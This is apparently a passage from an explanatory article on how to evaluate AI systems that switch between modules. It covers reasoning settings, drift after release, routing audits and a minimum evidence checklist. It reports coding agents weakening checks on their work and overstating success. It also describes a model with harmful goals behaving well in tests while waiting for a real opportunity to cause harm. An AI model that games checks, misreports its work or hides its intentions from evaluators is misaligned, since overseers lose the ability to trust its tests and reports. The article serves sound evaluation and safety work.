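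Test results can also depend on the product's settings. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model answered safety questions about as well as one trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an evaluator who tests only the default setting could miss this decline completely. The result comes from one small model given deliberately bad training, but testing both settings takes little extra effort.

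Kaplan also recommends that evaluators who find no change state how large a change they could have missed.

Systems also change after release. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Evaluators can catch such changes by repeating a fixed set of tests, but they must monitor real use to find failures on requests the tests don't include.

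Outside groups can do some of this monitoring. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, reports on 8,600 real coding agent sessions. In a public collection, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening checks on its work without permission, and 1.8% a severe case of overstating success. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 0.0% and 0.1%. The sessions differ in users, tasks and models, so the contrast has no single explanation, but it is a reason not to apply a failure rate from one group of users to another.

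Monitoring finds failures only after they happen. That may be acceptable for an overstated claim of success, which someone can correct, but not for a deleted database or stolen credentials.

### Closed models, hidden changes and new dangers

Outside evaluators can't record expert choices in a closed model, which seems to rule out routing audits for many of the most capable systems. RouteScan suggests a compromise in which a provider would give a regulator only the thread counts for each request, not the prompts, the answers or the model's internal numbers. In Lv and colleagues' privacy test, an attacker with these counts recovered no exact names, dates or diagnoses from medical prompts, but the counts weakly indicated whether a prompt concerned cancer.

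The arrangement depends on the provider being honest, since the regulator could not independently check the counts. The provider would also have to separate the counts for requests that share a batch. If a provider refuses to take part, outsiders can still use paired prompts, public conversations and repeated tests of the product. Those methods measure behaviour directly, which is what matters most, but they don't show evaluators where to look for untested failures.

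A second objection is that identical routing doesn't guarantee identical behaviour, because an expert can use different neurons for different subjects. Zhou and colleagues calculated how much two subjects could overlap in their most important neurons if they differed only in routing. The real overlap was lower, especially for the few most important neurons, so routing alone could not explain the difference. A matching signature can therefore rule out a large usage shift but not a within-module shift, and evaluators should never use it in place of checking the responses.

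The most serious objection is that tests have to be safe, so they can't include real opportunities to cause serious harm. Evaluators can't give an untested model real control of a power grid or a company's bank account, but people may give it such control after release. This difference is called the *safe-to-dangerous shift*. A model with harmful goals could behave well wherever its actions had no serious consequences and wait for a situation that was too expensive or complex to be a test. It could do this without being able to distinguish tests from real use in general, because it would need to recognise only one such opportunity.

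Deployment simulation doesn't solve this problem. Its conversations come from a time when models had fewer abilities and permissions, and its tool results are imitations. If a new model gets access to a payment system, the old conversations contain no examples of that access, and an MoE model may route the new requests in ways that no record covers. A simulation can also miss rare failures because its sample is too small. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

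Measuring test recognition runs into the same difficulty, because an evaluator can't confirm that a model treats a fake deployment as real without seeing how it behaves in a real one. Trusted human experts can partly address this by exploring both the tests and real working environments and trying to tell them apart. If skilled people with good tools fail, a model of similar ability might fail too. This argument weakens as models surpass those experts, and models may already be better than people at noticing small clues in text.

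Developers can also reduce the shift between evaluation and deployment by extending a model's permissions in small steps and monitoring it at each one, so that no step moves it far from conditions in which its behaviour is known. Limits on what the model can do without human approval remain useful even if every test was misleading.

### A minimum set of evidence

What follows is an inference from these studies, not an established standard. Before relying on test results for a system that switches modules, an evaluator should have at least:

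1. **A routing comparison.** Signatures from the tests and from real or simulated traffic, by stage of the response, with a null test for noise and extra tests on any route that deployment uses much more. For a product that switches between whole models, a count of which model answered is enough.
2. **A forecast of failure rates.** A deployment simulation that the developer compares with the assumption of no change and checks after release. Outsiders can use public conversations but should expect errors of a factor of three or more, and far larger ones for agentic work.
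3. **A paired-cue test.** The behaviours that matter most, with and without signs of a test, and with control pairs that differ in something irrelevant.
4. **Module interventions.** Changes in refusals and false claims when the evaluator suppresses or forces experts, compared with random experts and, where possible, a clean model.
5. **Results from the deployed system.** Key tests repeated with the compression, reasoning settings and routing rules that users will get, and repeated again after each significant change.
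6. **A list of untested powers.** Every consequential action that the system can take in deployment but could not really take in testing, with the safeguard that applies to each.

The second, third and fifth items need no access to the experts, so they are a realistic minimum for an outsider testing a closed model. The sixth needs only an honest account of what the system is allowed to do. That account may be very short for a chatbot with no tools. But for an agent that can spend money or change live software, a good score on the other five items doesn't make up for leaving out the sixth.
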